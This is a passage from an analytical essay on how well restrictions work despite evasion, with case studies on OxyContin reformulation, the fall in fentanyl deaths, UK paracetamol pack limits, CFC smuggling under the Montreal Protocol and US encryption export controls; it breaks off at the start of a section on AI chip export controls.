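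Evans, Lieber and Power (2018), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, looked more closely at the timing by testing each month from 2009 to 2011 as a possible turning point. August 2010, when Purdue changed the pill, best fitted the data on prescriptions of oxycodone, the active ingredient of OxyContin. September 2010 best fitted the data on heroin deaths. None of the seven other opioids that the DEA tracked showed a significant downward turn at that time.

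The most serious rival explanation for the rise in heroin deaths is a crackdown on Florida's "pill mills", clinics that prescribed and sold opioids on the spot, often to people who had driven from other states. In 2009 Florida received a quarter of all the oxycodone shipped in the United States. But most of the crackdown took effect in the second half of 2011, and heroin deaths began rising in August 2010, even in states whose residents seldom used the Florida clinics. By the end of 2014, heroin deaths had risen to about 3.5 times their earlier level in those states and 4.5 times in the states that relied on Florida. Evans and colleagues conclude that the crackdown explains at most a quarter of the increase in the states that relied on Florida.

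Both teams found no reduction in total deaths. Evans and colleagues say in their summary that a heroin death replaced each opioid death the new pill prevented. Their evidence is slightly weaker, because they found only that they couldn't rule out one-for-one replacement. Alpert and colleagues' estimates for total overdose deaths are also too imprecise to rule out a modest rise or fall. But if the new pill saved many lives in its first few years, it is surprising that neither team detected the effect.

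A rough calculation shows how a fall in misuse could leave deaths unchanged. Evans and colleagues estimate that about 0.15% of people who use painkillers recreationally die of an opioid overdose in a given year, compared with 0.5% of people who use heroin. At those rates, total deaths rise if more than 30% of those who give up painkillers move to heroin. In a survey of OxyContin users in treatment, about a third said they had switched to other drugs, 70% of them to heroin. People in treatment are probably more dependent than most users. Only a small minority of all recreational painkiller users ever move to heroin, but they were enough to cancel much of the benefit.

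The result also varied by state. Evans and colleagues divided the states into four groups by how much oxycodone they received and how many heroin deaths they had before 2010. In states with a lot of oxycodone and little heroin, the combined death rate from opioids and heroin grew more slowly after the change. Its growth did not slow in states with a lot of both, so displacement was strongest where heroin was already on sale.

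Both teams caution that they could study only the first few years. The people who moved to heroin were mostly existing users, and the new pill may have kept others from becoming dependent. However, Evans and colleagues' rough estimate of the long-run benefit is only about 120 fewer deaths a year. They also assume that heroin would not become more dangerous, but it was already becoming more dangerous by 2013.

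### Why did fentanyl deaths fall?

Around 2013, dealers in the United States began mixing heroin with fentanyl, a synthetic opioid about fifty times as strong. *Potency-Enhancing Synthetics in the Drug Overdose Epidemic* (Montero, Bourgois and Friedman, 2022) draws on years of fieldwork among drug users in Philadelphia and Tijuana to describe how fentanyl then replaced heroin. As a result, some people who had moved from OxyContin to heroin were soon taking something far more dangerous, often without choosing it.

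Restrictions on fentanyl have caused displacement too. In 2019 China banned all fentanyl-type drugs. Chinese sellers then shipped less finished fentanyl to the United States and more of its ingredients to Mexico, where traffickers made the drug.

Deaths from synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl, rose more than 25-fold over fifteen years and peaked at 76,000 in 2023. They began to drop sharply in the middle of that year, and by the end of 2024 the annual rate had fallen by over a third. In *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* (*Science*, 2026), Vangelov and colleagues argue that a major disruption of the fentanyl trade may explain much of the fall. They combined American and Canadian government data with discussions among users on Reddit, and found signs that fentanyl had become scarcer and weaker. According to Bloomberg's *US Overdose Deaths Drop as Fentanyl Supply Weakens,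 Study Finds* (2026), the disruption affected all of North America and was probably linked to tighter Chinese controls on ingredients.

Others give more credit to changes among drug users. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, points to safer patterns of drug use, wider access to naloxone (a medicine that reverses opioid overdoses) and caution among users who know how dangerous the supply has become. It calls the *Science* paper excellent, but treats a temporary shortage as one possible cause among several. Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* mentions another possible explanation, that many of the people at highest risk had already died.

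The drop in potency is the best evidence for a shortage, because deaths could have fallen without any change in the drug itself if users had become more careful or the most vulnerable had already died. Canada has different drug policies, but its producers also relied on Chinese ingredients, so the Canadian data support the shortage explanation too. A $344 million federal trial that helped communities expand naloxone and treatment found no significant reduction in deaths, which makes it harder to argue that naloxone was the main cause of the decline. Naloxone could still have contributed, since it is more likely to save someone who has taken a weaker drug.

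It is much less certain that Chinese controls caused the shortage. Deaths had already been falling for months when the American and Chinese presidents agreed in November 2023 to resume cooperation against drugs, and China did not put three more fentanyl ingredients under control until September 2024. Chinese officials may have acted quietly before the agreement, but the shortage could also have started in Mexico, where one faction of the Sinaloa cartel reportedly ordered its producers to stop making fentanyl in 2023. Vangelov and colleagues say only that the disruption was possibly tied to Chinese government actions.

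The fall in deaths has also lasted longer than the methamphetamine shortage of 1995. An eighteen-month shortage starting in mid-2023 would have ended around the end of 2024, but deaths were still falling when the *Science* paper came out in January 2026 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Either this shortage was unusually persistent, perhaps because several governments and cartels were involved, or other causes were keeping deaths down by then. Data from 2023 and 2024 alone can't show which. If potency recovers and deaths stay low, the supply explanation will look much weaker.

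### Paracetamol: a rule that anyone could evade

In September 1998 the British government limited the number of tablets in a pack of paracetamol, the painkiller Americans call acetaminophen. Paracetamol is safe when taken as directed, but an overdose can cause fatal liver damage, and the government was worried about rising deaths. The limit is stricter in supermarkets and other ordinary shops than in pharmacies. It is very easy to evade, because anyone can buy another pack at a second shop.

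*Long term effect of reduced pack sizes of paracetamol on poisoning deaths* (Hawton, Bergen and colleagues, 2013) projected the 1993 to 1998 trend in deaths in England and Wales forwards to the end of 2009 and compared it with the number of people who actually died. Counting suicides and deaths where the coroner could not determine intent, there were about 17 fewer deaths per quarter than projected. Over eleven and a quarter years, that makes 765 fewer deaths, a reduction of 43%. The results appear in more detail in a report on a wider research programme, *A multicentre programme of clinical and public health research* (Gunnell, Hawton, Bennewith and colleagues, 2013).

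Projecting a rising trend so far ahead can exaggerate the benefit, as it did for the forest projects that West and colleagues studied. Gunnell and colleagues' more cautious estimate, which assumes that deaths would not have risen further without the law, is still a fall of 36%.

Researchers disagree about whether the law caused the fall. Morgan and colleagues (2007), in *Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations to Reduce Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Poisoning*, looked at the six years before and after it and found that paracetamol deaths fell from an average of 212 a year to 154. They compared this fall with trends in other fatal poisonings and concluded that there was little evidence that the law was responsible. Buckley and Gunnell (2007), in *Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?*, remarked that this conclusion might puzzle readers. Researchers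 in Scotland, where the same law applied, found no effect on deaths.

The later study covered a longer period and answered some of this criticism. Deaths from poisoning with other drugs also fell after 1998, by 25%, but gradually, whereas paracetamol deaths dropped abruptly when the law took effect. Adjusting for the trend in other drugs hardly changed the estimate. The abrupt drop depends on the start date, though. Manufacturers had started to change their packaging in early 1998, and when the researchers moved the start date back to January, the downward trend remained but the sudden drop disappeared.

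A cruder calculation gives a lower estimate, closer to the sceptics' view. If paracetamol deaths would have fallen by 25% without the law, as deaths from other drugs did, the law would account for about 320 fewer deaths over the period, or 24% of those that would otherwise have occurred. Improved treatment for paracetamol poisoning during these years may also explain part of the decline. So the law probably saved several hundred lives, but 765 looks near the top of the range.

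Hospital data support the view that the law saved some lives. In Oxford, an average of 567 people a year came to hospital after a non-fatal paracetamol overdose before the law, and 602 a year afterwards. But earlier work by the same researchers had found that people were taking smaller overdoses, so the law seems to have made overdoses less dangerous but not less common. In England and Wales, doctors registered 61% fewer people for a liver transplant because of paracetamol than the earlier trend predicted, although this result was not statistically significant under the more cautious method.

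Gunnell and colleagues could not measure how many people turned to another method, but they found that the total number of suicides was falling over the same period, so any switching was too small to raise it. The harm to everyone else was small. Some doctors had feared that patients would switch to painkillers that irritate the stomach, but hospital admissions for stomach bleeding did not rise.

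### How long the wish lasts

Before the law, many patients told interviewers that they had acted on impulse and used medicine already in the house. This probably explains how a rule that was so easy to get around could work. A smaller pack at home matters to someone in a sudden crisis, who is unlikely to have planned ahead and may feel differently a few hours later. Having to go to another shop is a long delay in such a crisis, but a trivial one for someone who has been dependent on opioids for years and will still want them tomorrow.

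The same comparison helps explain why the 1995 methamphetamine shortage faded. Users still wanted the drug and would pay for it, which gave producers a reason to look for new ingredients, and demand was still there when they found them. Nobody earns much by helping a person in a crisis get round the British limit on paracetamol, so no smuggling trade developed to undermine it.

Restrictions can help even when demand stays steady. Hospital admissions halved in 1995 while methamphetamine was scarce, and the new OxyContin seems to have worked better where heroin was hard to find. In these cases, the effect depended on how long the shortage lasted and what other drugs were on sale. An official who can restrict a drug but not its nearest substitute should therefore first find out how dangerous the substitute is. If OxyContin users had switched to something less dangerous than heroin, the 2010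 change would probably count as a success.

Friction has limits even against impulsive acts. Ireland has stricter rules than Britain, with smaller packs and a limit of one per purchase, but these made no major difference to the size of overdoses, perhaps because shops followed them less closely. Scottish hospitals still admit about 5,800 people a year with paracetamol poisoning, according to *Still dealing with paracetamol overdoses*. Australia has recently reduced its pack sizes too. *A comprehensive overview of paracetamol poisoning admissions and long-term outcomes*, a study of hospital patients in New South Wales, supports that decision as a way to limit the harm from impulsive overdoses. It also found that many patients harmed themselves again, which smaller packs are unlikely to prevent, and recommends better care for them after they leave hospital.

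## Ozone-depleting gases: a ban with smuggling and secret production

Governments have done better against ozone-depleting gases than against heroin, partly because a refrigerator maker will switch to any gas that cools well at a reasonable price, while people who depend on opioids will go to great lengths to get them. Every country has joined the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that restricts these gases, and many people call it the most successful environmental treaty ever. Even so, smugglers traded the gases, factories made them in secret, and some large uses were never restricted.

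Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable gases that manufacturers once put in spray cans, refrigerators, air conditioners and foam. They stay in the air for decades and drift up to the ozone layer, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine that destroys ozone. In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring, a loss that became known as the ozone hole.

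### How the treaty works

The Protocol limits how much of each gas a member produces and consumes, where consumption means production plus imports minus exports. The 1987 version only required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the late 1990s, which would not have stopped chlorine from building up. Members tightened the schedule in 1990 and 1992, and rich countries agreed to end CFC production by 1996, while developing countries had until 2010.

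Members may not trade the gases with non-members, so a country that stayed out lost suppliers and customers as others joined. Rich members also pay into the Multilateral Fund, which covers the extra cost of converting factories in developing countries. UN agencies and the World Bank carry out the fund's projects, as the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) explains in *Expanding the Watch*.

The ban was therefore partial even if everyone obeyed it. For fourteen years developing countries could legally make gases that rich countries could not. Owners of old refrigerators could keep refilling them. Members also exempted some uses that had no good alternative, and airliners still carry the ozone-depleting gas halon 1301 to put out fires, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). The biggest exemption is for feedstocks, the gases that chemical companies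 use up to make other chemicals. Negotiators exempted them because they assumed that only about 0.5% would escape into the air and that production would decline.

### Smuggling in the 1990s

When rich countries stopped making CFCs, millions of cars still had air conditioners that needed them. Russia was still producing CFCs in breach of its obligations, and China and India were producing them legally. The United States taxed new CFCs heavily, so smugglers could undercut legal sellers by a wide margin. They often labelled new gas as recycled gas, which was legal to import.

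Common estimates of the illegal trade in the mid-1990s are around 20,000 tonnes a year, and some are nearly twice that. They are rough because nobody could count the shipments that customs officers missed. World production before the treaty was about a million tonnes a year, so the smuggling was roughly 2% to 4% of that amount.

CFC smuggling faded for reasons that did not apply to methamphetamine. Carmakers had switched to another refrigerant by the mid-1990s, so the smugglers' market shrank as people scrapped old cars. Donor countries also paid Russia to close its CFC factories, which it did by the end of 2000.

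### Catching the secret production of CFC-11

By 2010 governments were reporting almost no production of CFC-11, a gas used mainly to make insulating foam. Old foam and equipment still released some, but the amount in the air should have kept falling steadily.

Scientists can work out total emissions from measurements of the air alone. In round numbers, the atmosphere held 5.5 million tonnes of CFC-11 in the mid-2010s, and about 2% of it, or 110,000 tonnes, breaks down each year. If the total falls by only 45,000 tonnes in a year, emissions that year must have been 65,000 tonnes.

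*An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka et al., 2018, *Nature*) reported that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. A simple model of the atmosphere implied that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%. Changes in high-altitude winds could explain part of the slowdown, and more detailed simulations that included them suggested that the rise might have been as little as half that size. The gap in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown, which suggested new emissions in the north. At a station in Hawaii, CFC-11 was arriving together with other industrial gases, in a pattern that suggested a source in eastern Asia.

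Rigby and colleagues (2019) narrowed this down in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, also in *Nature*. They used stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma, where readings jump when the wind comes from a polluting area. They used weather models to trace where the air in each reading had been, then calculated which map of emissions best explained all the readings. Eastern China had released about 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with most of the increase coming from the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global rise. Nobody has located the rest, because large parts of the world are too far from any station.

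Meanwhile the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, had been telephoning and visiting Chinese foam makers. Eighteen companies told its investigators that they used CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternative and made good foam. China inspected factories and shut down some illegal producers. In 2021 two more papers in *Nature* reported the result. Montzka and colleagues found that global emissions had fallen by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, back to roughly their level before the rise. Park and colleagues found that emissions from eastern China had also returned to about their earlier level.

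The first published evidence of the rise came about six years after it began, and emissions dropped about a year later. Nobody can prove that enforcement caused the drop, but it is hard to think of another reason so many foam makers would have given up a cheap ingredient at once.

The amount of CFC-11 that escaped the ban looks larger if one counts gas made rather than gas released. The extra emissions of 13,000 tonnes a year were about 4% of CFC-11 emissions at their late-1980s peak. But foam releases its gas over decades, so *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* assumes that production for foam would have been about six times the extra emissions. That would be nearly 80,000 tonnes a year, or about a fifth of peak production, and most of it would still be in the walls of buildings and refrigerators.

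### How many years the leaks cost

If current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. These dates come from the 2022 edition of the scientific assessment that WMO and the UN Environment Programme sponsor every four years. The executive summary of the next edition is out, and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

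The simulations in *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole* suggest that the secretly produced CFC-11 had done very little damage by the time of the study. If it had been used in foam, and production had taken another ten years to end, Antarctic ozone recovery would be delayed by about two years. Emissions fell much sooner than that, so the real delay is probably shorter.

Legal emissions may do more damage than illegal ones. Reimann, Western and colleagues examined the feedstock exemption in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (2026). Feedstock use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6% of the gas escapes, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). Together, these figures imply emissions about nineteen times as high as if use had stayed level and 0.5% had escaped. At current rates, these emissions would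 delay recovery in the middle latitudes by seven years (range six to eleven), until about 2073. That date is much later than WMO's 2040, probably because it refers to chlorine and bromine levels rather than ozone itself, so the length of the delay is more useful here than the date.

The Protocol has never controlled dichloromethane, a common solvent that carries chlorine to the ozone layer. If emissions stay near their 2019 level, dichloromethane could delay Antarctic recovery by about five years, according to *Rapid increase in dichloromethane emissions from China inferred through atmospheric observations*. The gases that members chose not to restrict seem likely to delay recovery longer than the best-known case of cheating, though this ranking is only approximate because the three studies use different models and regions. In November 2025 members put off a decision on feedstocks, Earth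 Negotiations Bulletin reports.

The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor guide to compliance. The hole was the fifth smallest since 1992 in 2025, but the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring in 2026, mainly because of an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of cold winds around Antarctica. Paul Newman, who long led NASA's ozone research, says in The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) that the 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the air had held as much ozone-depleting gas as it did in 2000.

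### The world without a treaty

Newman and colleagues (2009) had earlier simulated a world without the ban in *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* They let production of the gases grow by 3% a year, which doubles it about every 23 years. The simulated world had lost 17% of its ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, compared with 1980. Skin-burning ultraviolet radiation more than doubled in the northern middle latitudes in summer. This damage is far greater than that from a leak that postpones recovery by two years.

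But this simulation assumes no regulation at all, which isn't the same as no treaty. The United States and a few other countries had banned most CFC spray cans in the late 1970s, before any international agreement, and others would surely have acted as the ozone hole grew. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that the cuts of the late 1980s looked much like what countries would have done voluntarily. Comparing the result with unchecked growth therefore overstates the treaty's effect, as happened with the forest projects that sold credits against alarming forecasts.

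The objection is strongest for rich countries in the early years. It is weaker for China and India, where use was rising quickly and which joined only after other members had promised the fund. A simulation over a shorter period is also less prone to error. Chipperfield and colleagues (2015) estimated that by 2013 the Antarctic hole would have been 40% larger without the Protocol. The treaty's true effect is probably well below Newman and colleagues' 67%, but it would have to be a great many times smaller than that for the smuggling and the secret factories to come close to cancelling it.

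The treaty also slowed global warming, because CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases. IISD reports estimates that the treaty's original measures will avert up to 1°C of warming by 2050.

### Why the leaks mattered so little

The treaty was easier to negotiate because governments had only a handful of CFC makers to deal with. DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's supply. People often cite this to explain the treaty's success, but it can't explain why the treaty held, because a small plant can make CFC-11, as the Chinese producers showed. The 1995 methamphetamine shortage also began with the closure of a few suppliers, and new ones replaced them within months.

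New suppliers did less damage to the ozone treaty because most customers had found something else to buy. The secret production supports this explanation. Many foam makers had switched from CFC-11 to a milder gas, HCFC-141b, but China then began phasing out that gas too, and CFC-11 probably became tempting again as the legal alternative grew scarcer. The substitutes also had drawbacks. When the United States banned CFC inhalers, the average amount that insured asthma patients paid for one rose from about $14 to $25. HFCs, which replaced CFCs in refrigerators, don't harm ozone but do warm the climate. In the 2016 Kigali Amendment, members agreed to cut HFCs by 80% by 2047, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). CFC users therefore moved to less harmful substitutes, whereas OxyContin users moved to heroin.

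Payment brought in countries that might have stayed out, and it closed the Russian factories, but it doesn't guarantee honesty. The fund granted China $150 million to shut down CFC production, and some Chinese firms made CFC-11 anyway. Funding is also getting tighter. The treaty's technical panel estimated that developing countries would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for 2027–2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. In November 2026 members agreed on $695 million, of which only $360 million is new, the Ozone Secretariat reports. If payment matters as much as its defenders think, compliance should get worse in the next few years.

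The most important factor may be that damage to the ozone layer depends on the total amount of gas in the air, so stopping 90% of emissions prevents roughly 90% of the damage they would do. A partial ban prevents an even larger share if damage grows faster than the total. If damage grew with the square of emissions, for example, the remaining 10% would cause only 1% of the harm. Even emissions that never stopped would add a limited amount to the air, because the gas breaks down. An extra 13,000 tonnes a year, with an average lifetime of fifty years, would level off at 650,000 tonnes in the air, about a tenth of the peak amount of CFC-11.

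Most drug deaths also add up in this way, which is why even a temporary shortage of methamphetamine did some good. The harm from nuclear weapons, germs and leaked secrets does not. A state with a tenth of the bombs it wanted can still destroy a city, and one leaked copy of a secret may be enough to do the damage.

The remaining advantage is that evidence of cheating crosses borders. Wind carried CFC-11 from China to Korean and Japanese instruments, where it could be measured without Beijing's permission, whereas inspectors had to be let into Isfahan and Russia's military laboratories. But the method depends on having a station downwind, and *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* used two sites inside China because they are more sensitive than the Korean station to emissions from provinces such as Zhejiang and Fujian. At the November 2026 meeting, members could not agree on arrangements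 for new stations in poorly covered regions, or on measures against illegal trade.

Air measurements also show what escaped, but not who made it or when. Measurements put China's HCFC-141b emissions at about 15,000 tonnes in 2017 and falling. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* reports that estimates based on reported use and the life of foam products had them peaking at 26,000 tonnes in 2018 or even higher in the 2020s. The gap may only mean that the estimates misjudged how quickly old foam releases its gas. There is a similar unresolved dispute over HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas, because the air contains more of it than governments' reports can explain. Members responded in November by encouraging countries to share their measurements voluntarily and asking the scientists for more analysis.

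## Encryption software: export controls that were abandoned

China's secret CFC-11 producers needed factories and raw materials, whereas anyone can copy software for free. The United States still restricted exports of encryption for about fifty years, and lifted most of the restrictions in 2000. People often cite these controls as the standard example of a useless rule, as Kapoor and Narayanan do in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. The controls failed to keep strong encryption from people who looked for it, but most people made no effort to find it.

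### Why the United States treated encryption as a weapon

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of bits, each a 0 or a 1. If the method has no other flaw, an eavesdropper has to try keys one by one, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. There are about a trillion 40-bit keys and 65,000 times as many 56-bit keys. Searching through all the 128-bit keys is beyond any ordinary computer that anyone could build. Encryption is "strong" if its keys are too long to find by trying them all, so what counts as strong changes as computers get faster.

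After the Second World War, armies and governments bought nearly all encryption equipment, and American intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading other countries' messages. The US government therefore put encryption on its munitions list. According to *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005), a company that wanted to sell abroad needed a separate licence for each customer. Getting one could take months, and software makers who sold through shops often didn't know who their customers were. Officials could also refuse a licence even if the buyer could easily get something just as good elsewhere.

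In the 1970s encryption stopped being mainly a military matter. IBM engineers developed the 56-bit Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977 for its sensitive but unclassified data. Academics, including Whitfield Diffie, invented a way for two people who have never met to set up a secret key over an open line. Online shopping and banking depend on this method, called public-key cryptography.

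The NSA tried to restrain academic cryptographers. One of its employees unofficially warned an engineers' institute that a conference talk by Stanford researchers might break export law, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). The researchers consulted their university's lawyers and gave the talk. The NSA also hoped that an expert committee would recommend legal limits on publication, but the committee proposed only that authors voluntarily send the agency their papers. After that, the government could do little to stop knowledge of encryption from spreading, though it could still control encryption products.

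### From 40 bits to almost no limit

In 1992 the NSA and the Commerce Department agreed with RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software, that companies could easily get permission to export products with keys of up to 40 bits. A personal computer of the time could find such a key in about a month.

By then a much stronger program, Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), was already circulating abroad. Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, had released it in 1991 as a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for illegally exporting munitions, but dropped the case in 1996 without explanation. During the investigation, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that a computer could easily scan. The government did not object to the book, though it said the same code on a disk needed a licence.

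In 1993 the government proposed the Clipper chip, which used 80-bit keys and was meant to replace DES. Federal agencies would hold a copy of each chip's key, in two parts, so that investigators could read messages when the law allowed, but hardly anyone bought the chip.

In 1996, a National Research Council panel concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm, and that companies should be free to export DES. Critics of the controls had expected the panel to back the government, because thirteen of its sixteen members had security clearances and many were former officials. Late that year, the government moved most encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's more lenient list. It also let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop systems that let investigators recover the keys.

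In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found a 56-bit key in less than three days with a machine that cost under $250,000. Two months later the government stopped requiring companies to promise to develop key recovery, which would give authorities a way to obtain keys, before they could export 56-bit products. But customers abroad already wanted 128-bit encryption.

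Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program as a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish its code online. A district court ruled in 1996 that the code was speech protected by the First Amendment, and an appeals court agreed in 1999. The appeals court then withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, but the government changed the rules first. No higher court settled whether the controls were constitutional.

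Under the new rules of January 2000, companies could sell encryption of any strength to almost any private customer abroad after a single technical review. Programmers could post open-source code if they notified the government. The controls were not completely abandoned, because the government kept some control over sales to foreign governments and over equipment for large communication networks, which Diffie and Landau describe as the main target of American eavesdropping. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) called the remaining controls effective. It reported that officials had denied only nine of 1,094 licence applications in the 2000 fiscal year, though companies may not have applied where they expected a refusal.

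### Why the controls gave way

Encryption was harder to control than uranium, which is scarce and heavy, because the hard part of encryption was an idea that researchers had already published. A competent programmer in any country could turn that idea into software, and everyone else could copy it. Open-source software made this even easier, because if an American operating system was exported without encryption, foreign programmers who had its source code could add their own.

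Foreign companies also sold encryption. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 foreign products from 35 countries, at least 167 of which used methods stronger than DES. An American industry lobby paid for part of the study, which didn't measure how many people bought the products. An earlier study by the Commerce Department and the NSA found that American software still dominated world markets and that some foreign products were less secure than their labels claimed. But customers couldn't tell the difference, so American companies could still lose sales to those products.

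The best-known example is Brokat, a German company that hardly existed in 1994. It offered German banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers, and by 1998 it reportedly had half of the European internet banking market. Its growth looks like good evidence that restrictions build up foreign competitors, although Brokat became insolvent in 2001.

In an order of November 1996, President Clinton declared that encryption exports could harm national security even where comparable products were available abroad, and that the facts about foreign availability were too secret for public disclosure or court review. The government may have had good reasons, but outsiders could no longer check whether buyers could get comparable products elsewhere, which was the most obvious sign that the controls were failing.

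Business and politics probably ended the controls. Companies couldn't trade safely on the internet without encryption, and most of their potential customers were abroad. By 1999 a bill to relax the controls had passed five committees of the House of Representatives. That September Vice President Al Gore, who was running for president and wanted support from Silicon Valley, announced that the government would make similar changes by regulation. The intelligence agencies had also become less keen on the controls. Officials had defended them in public by talking about terrorists, drug dealers and paedophiles, and their proposals had moved towards what police wanted, access to particular suspects' messages with a court order, whereas intelligence agencies wanted to listen to entire foreign networks secretly.

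### The case that the controls worked

The National Research Council concluded, partly from talking to senior officials, that one of the two main purposes of the controls was "to delay the spread" of strong encryption. The officials accepted that they would eventually lose some of their access. If delay was the aim, PGP's spread abroad does not prove that the controls failed.

Diffie and Landau think the controls were "remarkably effective" at reducing the use of encryption, even inside the United States, where it was always legal. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Making a strong version for Americans and a weak one for everyone else was expensive, and it showed foreign customers that they were getting the worse product. Security is also hard to add to a finished system. Many companies therefore built weak encryption into everything, or left encryption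 out.

A Commerce Department and NSA study summarised by Hoffman and colleagues found that the controls may have discouraged American companies from improving the security of general-purpose software. GILC's *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999), written by campaigners against the controls, calls them "the most powerful obstacle" to the spread of encryption. But opponents of a rule have an interest in emphasising its effects, and Diffie and Landau both worked for Sun Microsystems, which sold computers abroad. The agencies' finding is more persuasive because they ran the controls.

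Web browsers provide a rough measure of the delay. From the mid-1990s, Netscape offered a 128-bit edition to Americans and a 40-bit edition to everyone else. Users abroad who did not modify the browser had to wait until 2000 for 128-bit encryption, about five years after Americans could get it, although the government made earlier exceptions for banks. Many Americans also ended up with the weaker edition because it was easier to download.

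A Cato Institute paper called it "ridiculous" to think that foreign users wouldn't modify their software or look for something stronger. Some did, and an Australian programmer gave away a tool that upgraded the Netscape browser's weak encryption to full strength. But even people who wanted encryption found it hard to use. In 1999 the computer scientists Alma Whitten and Doug Tygar gave twelve volunteers 90 minutes to sign and encrypt an email with PGP, and most of them failed. Anyone could get PGP for free, but it was no substitute for encryption that worked automatically.

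Other things also slowed the spread of encryption, so the controls don't account for the whole delay. The National Research Council pointed out that new products take time to fit into existing systems and that companies don't hurry when a market is growing slowly. The use of encryption also didn't jump after January 2000, as it should have if the controls had been the main obstacle. Several years into the new rules, Diffie and Landau still described the encrypted share of the world's communications as "minuscule", and the share of pages that Firefox users loaded encrypted didn't reach half until early 2017. The controls may have contributed to this later delay, because engineers spent the 1990s building email and web systems that worked without encryption and were hard to change afterwards. But the five-year delay for browsers is the only part we can attribute to the controls with much confidence.

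Those years were probably valuable to the intelligence agencies because eavesdropping is easier when few people encrypt. Diffie and Landau explain that interception equipment has a fraction of a second to select a message for recording. When hardly anyone encrypts, it can search the content of most messages, and encrypted ones stand out as interesting. Once many people encrypt, the agency has to store far more messages and break them later, so even weak encryption is a serious nuisance. A machine that took one second to break a 40-bit key could read only 86,400 messages a day.

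A few thousand people using PGP therefore posed little threat to this kind of surveillance, and may even have drawn attention to themselves. But PGP did defeat the purpose officials gave in public, since terrorists and drug dealers could use it as easily as anyone else.

Nobody outside the agencies can say how much intelligence the delay produced, or whether it prevented any harm. Ending the controls did no obvious damage. Diffie and Landau found no evidence that encryption had contributed to the failure to prevent the attacks of 11 September 2001, and a senator who called for new controls a few weeks later got no support. But this is only one case, and agencies don't usually disclose which messages they couldn't read.

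### What the weak versions cost later

To comply with the controls, engineers had built a weak "export mode" into the software that secures web connections, and many websites still supported it fifteen years after the rules changed. In 2015 researchers found two weaknesses, FREAK and Logjam, that let an attacker between a user and a website switch their connection to the weak mode. The attacker could then break the key and read or alter the data sent over it.

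*A Messy State of the Union* (Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2017) reported that more than a quarter of secure web servers still supported the type of export mode that the FREAK attack exploited. Breaking a key took about seven hours and cost $100 in rented computing, and the NSA's public website was vulnerable, according to *FREAK Attack* (Princeton CITP, 2015). *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) found that a second attack, Logjam, affected 8.4% of the secure sites among the million most popular. Threatpost reported a third attack of the same kind within a year of the first.

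There is no public evidence that criminals used FREAK or Logjam before the researchers found them. Software companies share the blame for leaving obsolete code in place for so long, but neither attack would have been possible without the export mode. Adrian and colleagues note that its designers intended only the NSA to be able to break its keys. Faster computers and better mathematical methods eventually allowed a university team to break them too.

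In the 1990s, a criminal or foreign spy who wanted strong encryption could download PGP or buy a foreign product. A bank customer in Germany or a small business in Ohio mostly relied on whatever came with the computer and was slower to find a substitute, as scattered defenders can be in Commey's model. The controls probably delayed the wide adoption of strong encryption by several years without stopping any determined user, and most of those who had to wait were ordinary users who wanted protection.

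## AI chips: United States export controls on China

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licensed encryption exports when it was called the Bureau of Export Administration, began to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. Chips are easier to control than software because they can't be downloaded and very few companies can make the best ones. Even so, Chinese companies have bought weaker versions legally, smuggled stronger ones and rented many more in other countries.

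### Where the chokepoint is

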